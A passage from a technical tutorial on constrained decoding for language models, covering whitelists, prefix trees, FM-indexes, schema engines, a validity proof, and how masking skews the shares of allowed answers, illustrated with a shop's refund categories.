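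Dates are written as four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits, but not every string in that format is a real date. Xu and Bouyarmane tested a mask for such formats that stores the characters allowed at each position. It is very quick to build, but it can't exclude every invalid date. A mask that permits months 09 and 12 must also permit 19, because it allows 0 or 1 in the first place and 9 in the second. An automaton can block 19 if it tracks the month's first digit, and it can block 30 February if it tracks the month's length. Often it is easier to list the dates. Every day from 2000 to 2099 comes to 36,525 strings, and a returns form that accepts purchases from the last 30 days needs only 30, in a list the shop rebuilds each morning. Anyone who relies on a provider's ready-made date format should test it with 2026-02-30.

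### Free text

A whitelist must be finite, so it can't cover free text of unlimited length. A length limit makes the set finite but doesn't help much. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, and a list of them all would exclude nothing within the limit. A developer can instead replace free text with a narrower kind of answer.

One replacement for free text is a library of approved sentences. The shop might write 200 replies, have someone check each of them once, and treat them as 200 long categories. Templates add slots, as in "Your order [number] will arrive on [date]." The fixed words allow only one path, and each slot has its own list or automaton. If the customer has two open orders and the date can be any of the next 30 days, the template produces 60 well-formed sentences, of which at most two are likely to be true. Where the shop's own system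 has the delivery date, it should fill the slot and leave only the choice of template to the model. Such replies may also sound stiff.

Names from a database can also replace free text. In *From Retrieval to Generation*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) used a list of names to extend sets such as "Nevada, Texas, Ohio". They gave the model the text "They are US States: Nevada, Texas, Ohio," and let it continue only along a prefix tree of every name in the collection. A comma marks the end of each name, as the end token would if the name were the whole output. The tree also contains "China", so only the model's probabilities keep it out of a list of American states.

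The third replacement is to copy from a source. If the answer has to be a span (an unbroken run of words) from the customer's letter, the whitelist is the set of all spans in that letter. A 200-word letter has 20,100 spans, but the software doesn't need to list them. After each token, it only has to find every place in the letter where the text so far occurs and allow whatever comes next. In "the lid broke and the box broke open", "the" can be followed by "lid" or "box", and "the box" can be followed only by "broke".

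A copied span always appears in the document, but it can still mislead. For example, the model can copy "a late delivery" from "This is not a late delivery". The developer can prevent this error by allowing spans to start and end only at sentence boundaries. That makes the answers longer, and a whole sentence can still be out of date or depend on the one before it.

### An index of every phrase

A single letter is easy to search for the text so far, but searching millions of documents at every step requires an index. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2022) uses an FM-index, a compressed index of all the substrings in a collection of text. A prefix tree would work badly because a span can start at any word, so the tree would have to store the rest of the document from every starting point. In the paper's example, the FM-index allows only "tax", "dioxide"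 and "atom" after "carbon", because no other word follows "carbon" in the collection.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *RetroLLM*, explain the index with the word "banana". The version here stores the word backwards, so that the letters that come next can be read off directly. Write "ananab", add the marker $ for the end of the text, list every rotation of the result, and sort them with $ first:

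| Row | Sorted rotation | Last letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ananab | b |
| 2 | ab$anan | n |
| 3 | anab$an | n |
| 4 | ananab$ | $ |
| 5 | b$anana | a |
| 6 | nab$ana | a |
| 7 | nanab$a | a |

The last letter of each row stands just before the row's first letter in the backwards text, so in "banana" it comes just after. The search works like this:

1. The model writes "a". Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a", and their last letters are n, n and $. So "n" may come next, or the text may end.
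2. The model writes "n". The two n's in rows 2 to 4 are the first and second n's in the last column, so the search moves to the first and second rows that begin with "n", which are rows 6 and 7. Both end in "a", so only "a" may follow "an".
3. The model writes "a". The a's in rows 6 and 7 are the second and third in the last column, so the search moves to the second and third rows that begin with "a", which are rows 3 and 4. They end in n and $.

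After "ana", the model may write "n" or stop, because "banana" contains "ana" twice, once before an "n" and once at the end. Moving by counting works because the rows that end in a given letter and the rows that begin with it list the same places in the text in the same order. The index therefore needs to store only the compressed last column and a count of each letter. A real system uses tokens instead of letters.

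Bevilacqua and colleagues' index of about 21 million Wikipedia passages took up 8.8 gigabytes, compared with 13.4 gigabytes for the plain text, and it doesn't need a separate copy of the text. The work of finding the next tokens depends on the size of the vocabulary, not the size of the collection. They suggest using the method to limit a model to text from trusted sources. *LegalSearchLM* (2025) applies it to court cases, so every phrase the model generates occurs in a real case.

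Large collections make the pruning errors of beam search worse, because almost any short beginning occurs somewhere in them. Li, Jin and colleagues give the example of a model looking for the capital of France, which starts with "The capital of" and can end up copying a sentence about the capital of America. When they simply constrained a model to the whole of Wikipedia, its first passage contained the answer to 13.1% of the questions in a standard question set. Their full system reached 51.6%. It first generates a few key phrases, uses them to choose a small set of documents, and then copies only from those. It also had extra training and a second model that scored upcoming text, so narrowing the collection explains only part of the gain.

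The choice of what to index also matters. Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *From RAG to RICHES*, considered titles, paragraphs, sentences and propositions, which are short statements that make sense alone. The sentence "He has 7M followers on Twitter" is unclear without the sentences around it, so the proposition names Tom Cruise. But another model writes the propositions, and any mistake it makes goes onto the list as an approved statement.

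The system alternates between copying statements and writing freely. It uses a full beam for the copied parts, where an early mistake is hard to undo, and greedy decoding for the rest. The mask constrains only the copied statements, so the model's own text can still contradict them. For example, when asked who in the Bible had a baby at 100, the system copied a statement that Sarah was 90 when Isaac was born and another that Abraham was 100, and then answered "Sarah and Abraham".

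Messy source text needs cleaning before it goes into the index. Sellers on JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, fill product titles with keywords in no particular order. In *Generative Retrieval with Preference Optimization for E-commerce Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) split each title into units such as brand and size, sorted the units into a consistent order, and cut the result into short spans. For searches with only one matching product, a system that used the original titles found the product among its first 500 results 1.8% of the time, compared with 37.6% for a system that used the reordered spans and the same basic training.

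### A new list for each query

A list can also be built for a single message. Suppose the shop sells 40,000 products and a customer asks about "the blue teapot". An ordinary search engine finds the 30 closest product names, and these, plus "none of these", become the whitelist. This list is short enough to include in the prompt, so the model has all the options in its input before it chooses one.

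The search engine now limits accuracy, because the mask blocks the right answer if the right teapot isn't among the 30. In preliminary tests, Xu and Bouyarmane found that a shortlist of 20 contained the right entry 97% of the time for place names but only 87% for medical codes. With those medical shortlists, even a perfect model would be wrong or have to abstain in 13% of cases. They suggest doubling the shortlist when the first one fails and then falling back on the full list. The system must first detect the failure, and a "none of these" answer is the most direct signal.

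In *1-PAGER* (2023), the list of allowed words shrinks as the model writes. The model generates a series of keywords, and each must occur in a document that also contains all the earlier ones. At first, any word in the collection is allowed. After the model writes "carbon tax", only words from documents containing that phrase are allowed, so at least one document always matches all the keywords.

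### Fields that depend on each other

Most records have several fields. If each has its own list, the mask permits every combination. With France and Japan as countries, and Paris, Lyon, Tokyo and Osaka as cities, there are eight possible records, and four of them are impossible, including "Paris, Japan". A conditional tree removes these by making the second list depend on the first answer:

```
start
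├── France
│   ├── Paris
│   └── Lyon
└── Japan
    ├── Tokyo
    └── Osaka
```

In OpenAI's schemas, a developer can make the allowed cities depend on the country with `anyOf`, which lists alternative structures for one part of the reply. One alternative sets the country to France and lists the French cities, and the other does the same for Japan. OpenAI doesn't allow `anyOf` at the top level of a schema, so the alternatives have to go inside a field such as "address". The model writes fields in the schema's order, so the developer decides which comes first.

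The order matters when the model makes a mistake. If it wrongly starts with "Japan" for a customer in Lyon, the tree forces it to choose Tokyo or Osaka, and the record then has two errors that are consistent with each other. Separate lists would have allowed "Lyon, Japan", which a simple check would catch. Where the message names the city, it is better to ask for the city first and derive the country from it. For some fields, it may be best to keep separate lists and have a person review any record with an impossible combination.

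OpenAI's weather example shows the same gap with numbers. The unit can be F or C, and the temperature can be any number from −130 to 130. Those limits make sense in Fahrenheit, but the schema also accepts 130 degrees Celsius, far above any air temperature on record. Splitting the schema into two alternatives, each with one unit and its own range, would fix this.

The model in *GenIE* (Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues, 2021) reads a text and writes its facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, using names from Wikidata, a public database. Its 5,891,959 entities and 857 relations allow about 3 × 10¹⁶ triplets (the paper's estimate, 10¹⁵, is too low). Because no tree could hold them all, GenIE works on two levels. The upper level tracks which part of the triplet comes next, using special markers that the model writes before each part and at the end of the triplet. The lower level is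 a prefix tree of entity names or of relation names, depending on the part. Subjects and objects share the entity tree, and the names take up only about 200 megabytes.

The GenIE paper states that the system produces only valid triplets, but "valid" here means only that each of the three names is on the list. The mask would accept a triplet in which the Mona Lisa is married to Japan. A stricter design could use the relation to limit the object, so that "place of birth" allows only places. Even though every name it produced was on the list, GenIE's F1 on the large set of names was 68 when every fact counted equally and 34 when every relation counted equally, so it did much worse on relations that were rare in its training data.

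### Keeping the list up to date

Lists go out of date. The American diagnosis catalogue changes every October, and a system that still uses last year's tree can output codes that insurers no longer accept and can't output the new ones. GenIE takes its names from an August 2019 copy of Wikidata. If a text mentions someone who became notable later, the mask makes the model pick an older name, even though it could write the new one without the mask.

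A prefix tree is easy to update because the software can rebuild it in well under a second, even for a long list. An FM-index is harder to update, since Bevilacqua and colleagues needed about six hours to build theirs on a single processor thread. However, they point to versions that can accept changes without a full rebuild.

The shop should add a new category to the database before adding it to the whitelist, and remove a retired one from the whitelist before removing it from the database. Otherwise, for a time, the model will output entries that the database rejects. OpenAI warns more generally about schemas drifting away from the program's own data types, and recommends generating one from the other or adding an automatic check that runs whenever either changes.

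Entries missing from the list are hard to detect from the output because every output looks valid. The best automatic signal is the number of "none of these" answers. Reading a small random sample of records each month will catch cases where the model chose a similar entry instead.

Exact duplicates do little harm, since a tree merges them, but they can make a list look longer than it is. Xu and Bouyarmane's test list of 1,000 tool names appears to contain only 590 different ones. Near duplicates such as "wrong item" and "incorrect item" split both the probability and the shop's records between two categories. A name can also refer to two things. If two customers are called John Smith, the model can write the name correctly without identifying which customer is meant. Josifoski and colleagues avoided this by dropping every entity without an English Wikipedia page, which left only unique names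 but also removed real entities from the list. A shop can't drop its customers, so it should add a distinguishing detail to the name, such as a town or a customer number.

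## What exactly is guaranteed, and when does the guarantee fail?

Masking comes with a guarantee precise enough to prove. Suppose the whitelist W is finite and has at least one entry, the software stores each entry as one fixed sequence of tokens, and the mask follows two rules at every step:

- It opens a token if, and only if, the tokens so far, with that token added, are the beginning of a stored sequence or a whole one.
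- It opens the end token if, and only if, the tokens so far are a complete stored sequence.

Then the model's output is an entry in W, and the model finishes within D + 1 steps, where D is the number of tokens in the longest stored sequence. The proof follows a partial answer down the prefix tree:

1. Before the first token, the partial answer is empty and sits at the root.
2. Every open token leads from the current node to one of its children, so the partial answer is always a path in the tree.
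3. The model always has a token to choose. The tree contains only paths that lead to entries, so each node either completes an entry, which opens the end token, or has at least one child.
4. Each token moves the answer one level down. After at most D tokens the path has no children left, and only the end token is open.
5. The model can stop only by choosing the end token, which is open only at complete entries. The output is therefore on the list.

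The longest entries on the refund list have three tokens, so the model needs at most four steps.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's probabilities or the selection rule, so even a model with random weights would reach 100% validity. But the software must apply the mask before any other filter. If it first keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, it may discard every allowed one.

A character tree allows several tokenizations of one entry, so the rules apply to the text so far. D is then the number of characters in the longest entry, since each token adds at least one character. Step 3 also requires that the vocabulary can spell the rest of every path. If a model wrote "ref" and had no token for "e" or "er", it would be stuck partway through "refer". Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, rule this out by assuming that every single character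 is also a token.

### Why a list always finishes and a grammar may not

A grammar is a set of rules that can describe infinitely many strings, such as all valid JSON texts. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, proved that if a model stops generating under a grammar's mask, its output follows the grammar's rules. They didn't prove that the model stops, because step 4 relies on a longest entry, which an infinite set doesn't have.

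In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that keeps opening braces in JSON. Each brace is legal because the model could close it later, but if the model reaches its token limit first, the output is broken. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 128 tokens to write function calls, which are requests to run a piece of software. With an ordinary mask, about 95% of its JSON calls met the constraint. A mask that also accounted for the remaining tokens raised this to 100%. Both masks slowed generation by 10% or less.

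Their mask works backwards from the complete answers to find which states can still reach one within the token limit. A whitelist could use the same idea, but with room for only two tokens, including the end token, the mask would leave "approve" and "reject" and remove the other two outcomes, so the shop would do better to raise the limit.

An enum inside a longer JSON reply keeps its own value short, but it doesn't by itself limit the rest of the reply, which may contain free text, lists of any length or unlimited whitespace. OpenAI warns that in its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, the model may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON.

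### Replies that stop early

The guarantee covers only answers that end with the end token. If the shop limits output to one token and the model is generating "approve with conditions", the software returns only "approve". That answer is also on the list, so checking it against the list won't reveal the error, and the customer gets an unconditional refund.

A reply can be cut off partway through an entry, so the program has to check why it ended. In one of OpenAI's interfaces, the finish reason is "length" when the reply hit the token limit and "content_filter" when a filter cut it off. A stop string, which is text the developer has chosen to end the reply, can also cut an entry short if the entry contains it.

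Refusals are another exception. OpenAI's models may decline a request for safety reasons, and OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field because it may not fit the schema. Anthropic marks refusals with a stop reason (*Handling stop reasons*). A program that reads only the expected field may crash or store an empty value. If the shop runs its own model under a strict whitelist, there is no separate refusal field, so the model must pick an entry even when it would otherwise have refused.

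The shop should accept an entry only if the reply ended normally, contains no refusal and exactly matches an item on the list. The last check is an ordinary lookup, and it also catches some faulty masks.

### Faulty masks and unsupported features

A mask can be wrong in two ways. If it allows a token that leads off the list, the output may be invalid, which breaks the guarantee. If it blocks a token that leads to an allowed answer, every output is still valid, but the model can't reach some of the answers. The right answer may be one of them, with no visible sign that it was removed.

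*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained-decoding engines on thousands of real schemas. The open-source engines ran with a small Llama model and had 40 seconds to prepare each schema and 40 seconds to generate output. The table gives the share of schemas each engine accepted and the share of those accepted schemas for which it produced valid output. "Hard" schemas have 100 to 500 fields.

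| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI accepted few of the hard schemas, but its output was valid for every schema it accepted. Bad masks explain only some of the low figures for the other engines. Outlines failed mainly because it ran out of time, and enums were among the features that could take it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process.

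The same team ran the official JSON Schema tests, which cover 45 feature categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid text in 38 categories, against 8 for Outlines, 7 for llama.cpp and 1 for Guidance. But XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories, while the other three engines failed in 25 to 42. XGrammar mostly accepted rules that it didn't fully enforce, while the others rejected them. Rejection is safer because the developer sees an error before any bad record reaches the database.

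Schema coverage is still incomplete in newer work. *DConstrain* (2026) describes an engine for diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. Unsupported schema features caused 789 of its failures, or 13.7% of the benchmark, while known bugs or unresolved behaviour caused only nine. One schema requires a value to match exactly one of several types, including integer and number. The value 5 is invalid because it matches both, but an engine that checks only that a value matches at least one type would let it through. The paper also reports that XGrammar accepted some complete JSON texts that the original schema forbids.

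Bhat and colleagues found a subtler bug when they wrote the first computer-checked proof of a complete grammar-masking algorithm. The published algorithm, GreatGramma, allowed the end token at the automaton's starting state so that it could handle empty input. With a pattern that allows "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, the automaton returns to that state after "ab", so the model could stop there even though "ab" isn't a complete answer. They fixed this by adding a separate starting state that the algorithm never revisits. A prefix tree can't have this bug because no path returns to the root. The proof covers the corrected algorithm under stated assumptions, not other engines.

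Plain lists are much easier for an engine than full schemas. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) tested XGrammar on closed lists, with names that included quotation marks, line breaks and 256-character strings. XGrammar accepted all 90 strings on the lists and rejected all 772 others, including near-misses and fragments of real entries. This is good evidence that it enforces ordinary whitelists correctly, although a test of whole strings could miss a fault in how the engine matches tokens to characters. Unusual characters deserve particular attention, because *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results for its own method but traces some of the remaining errors to a component that mishandled Unicode.

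The mask doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so the shop can test its list without running the model. It can feed every entry through the mask token by token, confirm that the mask allows the end token only after a complete entry, and then try some strings that nearly match an entry.

Some failures happen before the model writes anything. For example, OpenAI returns an error for an unsupported schema. It allows at most 1,000 enum values, and a single enum with more than 250 values can have at most 15,000 characters in total. A list of 600 product names of 30 characters each would be too long.

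*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) measured how such limits can affect a large job. It tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDFs, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the companies' structured-output modes. Valid results fell from 107 of 210 to 77. Most of the drop occurred because every provider's structured mode rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid results in prompt mode. No model produced valid output in either mode for financial reports with 369 fields. These results are weak evidence about a field with four options, but they show that a 100% guarantee applies only to requests that the provider accepts and the model completes.

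Some products may offer "structured output" but only put the format in the prompt. A developer can test for this by supplying a whitelist of two nonsense strings, such as "xqz1" and "xqz2", and asking the model to reply "yes". With a working mask, the output must be one of the nonsense strings, an error or a refusal, so a reply of "yes" means there is no effective mask.

### Generating freely and retrying

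The alternative is to let the model write freely, check the reply against the list and try again if it doesn't match. On the refund request, P(W) is 0.429, so each sampled reply has a 57.1% chance of failing. The chance that five in a row fail is 0.571⁵, or about 6%, so at least one of five tries succeeds about 94% of the time.

Sampling freely until a reply is on the whitelist W keeps the model's own proportions among the allowed answers. If P(W) is the total probability of those answers, a given answer is the first success on try k with probability (1 − P(W))ᵏ⁻¹ × p(answer), and summing over all tries gives p(answer) / P(W). For the refund list, that is 52.4% for "reject", 25.2% for "approve with conditions", 14.0% for "approve" and 8.4% for "refer to manager". Sampling with a mask generally gives different proportions. Dang and colleagues used repeated free sampling as their reference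 for the correct proportions.

The cost depends on P(W):

| P(W) | Average tries needed | Success within five tries | Tries for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | over 99.99% | 2 |
| 0.429 | 2.3 | 94% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 41% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5% | 459 |

These figures apply to one message at a time, and P(W) varies between messages. If 43% of messages always produced a valid reply and 57% never did, the average would still be about 0.429, but retrying would not help. Something like this can happen in practice. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five small models on 14 tasks. Without a mask, four models failed on one to three tasks each, and resampling at three temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is) showed that the failures were systematic. Masking with two different engines brought every model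 to 100% validity. Greedy decoding gives the same reply on every retry, so the developer has to change the prompt or switch to sampling.

Retrying is the better choice when P(W) is high and the provider has no mask or rejects the schema. It also suits rules that are awkward to build into a mask, such as whether an order number belongs to the customer writing in. Free sampling is also better for a developer who wants to know how the model divides its probability among the answers. Off-list replies can be useful too. If the model answers a question about opening hours with "this is not a complaint", the shop learns that the message is in the wrong place, which a mask without an abstention option would hide.

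A mask is better when P(W) is low or the reply has to arrive within a fixed time. The shop can also combine the two methods by trying once without a mask and applying the mask only if the reply isn't on the list, which limits the work to two runs. The answers then no longer appear in exactly the same proportions as in free sampling, but the proportions stay close when most first tries succeed.

Some requests still need a retry even with a mask. Anthropic advertises that developers need no retries for schema violations, but if the token limit cuts a reply short, they have to run the request again with a higher limit. Repeating a refused request unchanged is less likely to help.

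### What the proposition leaves out

The proof doesn't use the customer's message, so it still holds if the customer writes that the teapot's lid is broken and the model picks "late delivery". It also holds if the message isn't a complaint at all.

Longer outputs can satisfy a schema and still be useless. In one of Chavan's tasks, a model had to search the web and then email the results. Under the mask, it made both function calls and filled in every required field, but the email body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

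The proposition also applies to each list separately, so two valid fields can contradict each other, as in "Paris, Japan", unless the developer builds one tree for the combination. The same proof shows that the model can never give the right answer if it isn't on the list.

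## Why can masking change which allowed answer is chosen?

When several answers are on the list, masking can also change how often the model gives each of them. The natural standard for measuring this change is the model's own probabilities with the off-list answers removed:

target(answer) = p(answer) / P(W)

Free sampling with retries produces exactly these shares, and masked sampling usually doesn't.

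### Where the blocked probability goes

At each step, masked sampling divides the probability of the chosen token by the feasible mass Z. Multiplying the steps of one answer together gives

masked(answer) = p(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) and *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) both derive this formula. Masked sampling divides each answer's probability by the product of the feasible masses along that answer's path, whereas the target distribution divides every answer's probability by the same number, P(W).

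For the refund list, the feasible mass is 0.60 at the first token (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05). After "approve" it is 0.7, because the list allows the end token (0.2) and "with" (0.5). At every later step only one token is allowed, so the feasible mass is that token's probability.

| Answer | Model's own probability | Target share | Product of feasible masses | Share with masked sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
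| reject | 0.225 | 0.524 | 0.540 | 0.417 |
| approve with conditions | 0.108 | 0.252 | 0.302 | 0.357 |
| approve | 0.060 | 0.140 | 0.420 | 0.143 |
| refer to manager | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.437 | 0.083 |

An answer gains when its product is below P(W), which is 0.429 here, and loses when it is above P(W). "Reject" falls by about 11 percentage points, and nearly all of that goes to "approve with conditions".

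The shift comes from disallowed texts that begin with an allowed token. Of the 0.30 probability on "approve", 0.132 belongs to texts such as "approve immediately", which stop matching any allowed answer after that token. The first mask can't remove this 0.132, because two allowed answers also begin with "approve". When later masks block those texts, rescaling gives their probability to the two answers, whereas the target would share it among all four.

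To get the target shares, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the unmasked model would go on to complete an allowed answer. Alpay and Senturk call this chance the survival probability. It is 0.56 after "approve" (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), 0.9 after "reject" and 0.729 after "refer". Multiplying these by the first-token probabilities and rescaling gives the target shares of 39.2%, 52.4% and 8.4%, whereas the mask gives 50.0%, 41.7% and 8.3%.

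They also proved that masking is exact at a given step if and only if all the allowed tokens have the same survival probability. A list of one-token labels nearly meets this condition when the end token is about equally likely after each label. Such a list can have a tiny P(W) without distortion.

Low feasible mass at a step doesn't change the answers' relative shares when every answer passes through that step. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return the result in a JSON object. The model gave almost no probability to the required opening characters, and under the mask it answered 27 instead of 14. They attribute the error to distortion from low feasible mass, but every possible answer starts with the same brace and field name, so by their formula those steps divide every answer's probability by the same number. A more likely cause is that the model had to answer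 before doing any working, since 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step, and the model answered 14 when it could write a draft first. The forced opening may also have affected its later predictions, but that effect is separate from the reweighting.

### When the less likely answer wins

In the refund example, "reject" remains the most common answer under masked sampling. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the order changes. A customer wants something related to soccer shoes, and the catalogue contains "soccer gloves", "used shirts" and "used soccer shoes" but not "soccer shoes". For the first word, the model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.6 and "used" 0.4. After "soccer", it gives "gloves" only 0.1, because it would nearly always write "shoes". After "used", it gives "soccer"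 0.9, and then "shoes" 0.9.

Ignoring end tokens, "soccer gloves" has a joint probability of 0.06 and "used soccer shoes" has 0.324. Under the mask, "gloves" is the only word allowed after "soccer", so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1. Masked sampling then returns "soccer gloves" 60% of the time and "used soccer shoes" 36% of the time. If the remaining 0.1 after "used" goes to "shirts", renormalizing the joint probabilities over the allowed answers would give 14% and 76%. Greedy decoding is even worse because it starts with "soccer" and so always returns "soccer gloves".

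Beam search finds the shoes if it ranks partial answers by the model's raw probabilities:

| Step | Raw scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | soccer 0.60, used 0.40 | soccer 0.60, used 0.40 |
| 2 | used soccer 0.36, soccer gloves 0.06, used shirts 0.04 | soccer gloves 0.60, used soccer 0.36, used shirts 0.04 |
| 3 | used soccer shoes 0.324 | used soccer shoes 0.36 |

With raw scores and a beam width of 2, the search keeps "used" at the first step and picks the shoes, which score 0.324 against 0.06 for the gloves. With rescaled scores, the gloves lead by 0.60 to 0.36, and no beam width can change that, because even a search that kept every candidate would rank them first. The museum example had the same problem. On the refund list, rescaled beam search still picks "reject", by 0.417 to 0.357, so a test on a few easy cases might not reveal that a program rescales.

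A more reliable test is to run the search with no length penalty and a beam as wide as the list, then add up the probabilities it returns. The sum is 1 if the program rescales and P(W) if it doesn't.

Distortion therefore mostly affects sampling and greedy decoding. Rescaling doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks at any single step, because it divides the probabilities of all the allowed tokens by the same number. Greedy decoding goes wrong when it commits to "soccer" because of a product that isn't for sale. Beam search on raw scores can make the same mistake through pruning, but a wider beam reduces the risk.

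Masking can't make a valid answer less likely than it was without a mask, because it divides the answer's probability by a product of feasible masses, which is never above 1. Nguyen and colleagues use this to show that masked sampling gives the right answer at least as often as a single unrestricted attempt, provided that the answer is on the list and the prompt and format stay the same. Masking raises the probability of "Used soccer shoes" from 0.324 to 0.36, while retrying until a reply is valid would raise it to 0.76.

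### How large can the distortion be?

Researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(target share / masked share) over answers drawn from the target. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical, and only 0.03 for the refund list.

Ye and colleagues proved that the KL divergence can be much larger. Let p_b = 1 − P(W) be the total probability of all off-list texts. For any value of p_b, some model and list give a KL divergence at least of the order of ln(1/(1 − p_b)), which grows without limit as p_b approaches 1.

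Their proof constructs such a case from two tokens and answers of length two. With p_b close to 0.9, the numbers could be:

- Two allowed answers start with the first token and have a probability of 0.05 each.
- A third allowed answer starts with the second token and has a probability of 0.0009.
- An off-list text also starts with the second token and has a probability of 0.8991.

The third answer should get less than 1% of the samples, but it gets 90% because the mask has to allow the second token, which has a total probability of 0.9. The KL divergence is about 2.2.

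The theorem proves only that a bad case exists for every p_b, although they describe the bias as universal. It doesn't imply that every list with a small P(W) is badly distorted, and some, such as the one-token labels above, aren't distorted at all.

The reweighting formula also limits how much masking can change the answers' shares. An answer's masked share is never below its unrestricted probability, and those probabilities add up to P(W) across the allowed answers. Masking can therefore move at most 1 − P(W) of the total share between answers, and the KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/P(W)). The constructed case nearly reaches this limit.

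| P(W) | Most that masking can move | Highest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 percentage points | 0.05 |
| 0.429 | 57 points | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 90 points | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 99 points | 4.6 |

When the prompt lists the allowed answers and the model uses them, P(W) moves toward 1 and masking can distort the choice less. The risk of distortion is highest when the list is too long to fit in the prompt, because the model then has to predict the catalogue's wording without seeing it there.

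Wu and colleagues studied that situation by taking a model whose probabilities are perfect over all possible documents and restricting it to a random subset, as if it had moved to a new catalogue. Even this model gets the first token's probabilities wrong, because it has no information about how many of the likely documents under each token are in the catalogue. Suppose all documents are equally relevant, and three catalogue entries start with one token and one starts with another. The correct probabilities are 75% and 25%, but if the model gives the two tokens equal probability, the mask makes them 50% each.

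Dang and colleagues give a smaller example of the same effect. A model writes three binary digits at random, and the constraint allows exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3, but masked sampling gives 100 probability 1/2 because it is the only valid string that starts with 1.

Wu and colleagues proved that the first-token error grows when the model concentrates its probability on a few documents. In their simulations, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.19 for an even distribution to about 6 for a very concentrated one. They point out that the mismatch wouldn't arise if the model had been trained on the restricted catalogue, because its probabilities would already account for the missing documents. A shop with a stable list and enough past cases could train its model this way, though it would have to retrain it after large changes to the list.

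### Repairing the shares

When the list is short, the software can score every answer and sample from the exact target distribution. The methods below are for grammars and for lists too long to score in full.

The method from Ye and colleagues, called DISC, corrects masked samples after drawing them:

1. Draw an answer with an ordinary mask, and multiply its feasible masses together to get x.
2. Accept the answer with probability x.
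3. If it is rejected, draw again, up to K times.
4. If all K draws fail, draw K new answers and choose one of them with probability proportional to its x.

Masked sampling divides each answer's probability by x, and step 2 multiplies it by x. On the refund list, a draw produces "reject" 41.7% of the time, and step 2 accepts it with probability 0.54. The probability that "reject" is both drawn and accepted is therefore 0.225, which is the model's own probability for it. Accepted answers therefore appear in exactly the target shares.

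Each draw succeeds with probability P(W), as in free sampling, but every draw is a valid answer, so step 4 always has something to return. For the refund list with K = 4, all four draws fail about 11% of the time, and the method needs 2.5 draws on average. With P(W) = 0.01, all four fail 96% of the time, so the result nearly always comes from the approximate fourth step.

Ye and colleagues bound the remaining KL divergence, up to a constant, by

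p_bᴷ / (1 − p_b) × (√(p_b(1 − p_b)/K) + p_b/K)

The bound shrinks to zero as K grows, so the method is exact in the limit. But at P(W) = 0.01 and K = 4, the bound is about 29, far above the ceiling of 4.6 for plain masking, so it guarantees nothing.

They tested DISC on lists of millions of entries from Wikipedia and DBpedia, a public database derived from Wikipedia. The first three rows below use the trained models of De Cao and colleagues, and the last two use a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with three examples in its prompt. The scores run from 0 to 1, and K = 1 should be equivalent to plain masking.

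| Task | Plain masking | DISC, K = 1 | DISC, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the entity in a text (first model) | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Naming the entity in a text (second model) | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.789 |
| Finding the relevant page | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Finding DBpedia entries | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.735 |
| Checking climate claims | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.295 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The one large gain, on DBpedia, includes 0.040 that appeared at K = 1, where the correction does nothing, so about 0.095 is a better estimate of the correction's effect. The DBpedia task also had only 400 queries.

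Beam search helped the second entity-naming model more than DISC did. Plain masking with a beam width of 2 scored 0.807, compared with 0.789 for DISC with K = 4 and no beam, and combining the two gave 0.810. For a developer who wants one best answer, a slightly wider beam is therefore a better first thing to try. DISC is more useful for drawing varied answers in the right proportions.

To save time, DISC also checks only the 50 most probable tokens at each step against the list. Ye and colleagues argue that this is harmless, because those 50 tokens hold nearly all the probability and many systems discard the rest anyway. They compared limits of 50 to 1,000 tokens and found little difference, but they used a model trained to write Wikipedia titles. A model that hasn't learned the list may rank every allowed token below the top 50, especially when P(W) is small. DISC could then miss the right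 answer or find no allowed token.

### Correcting during generation

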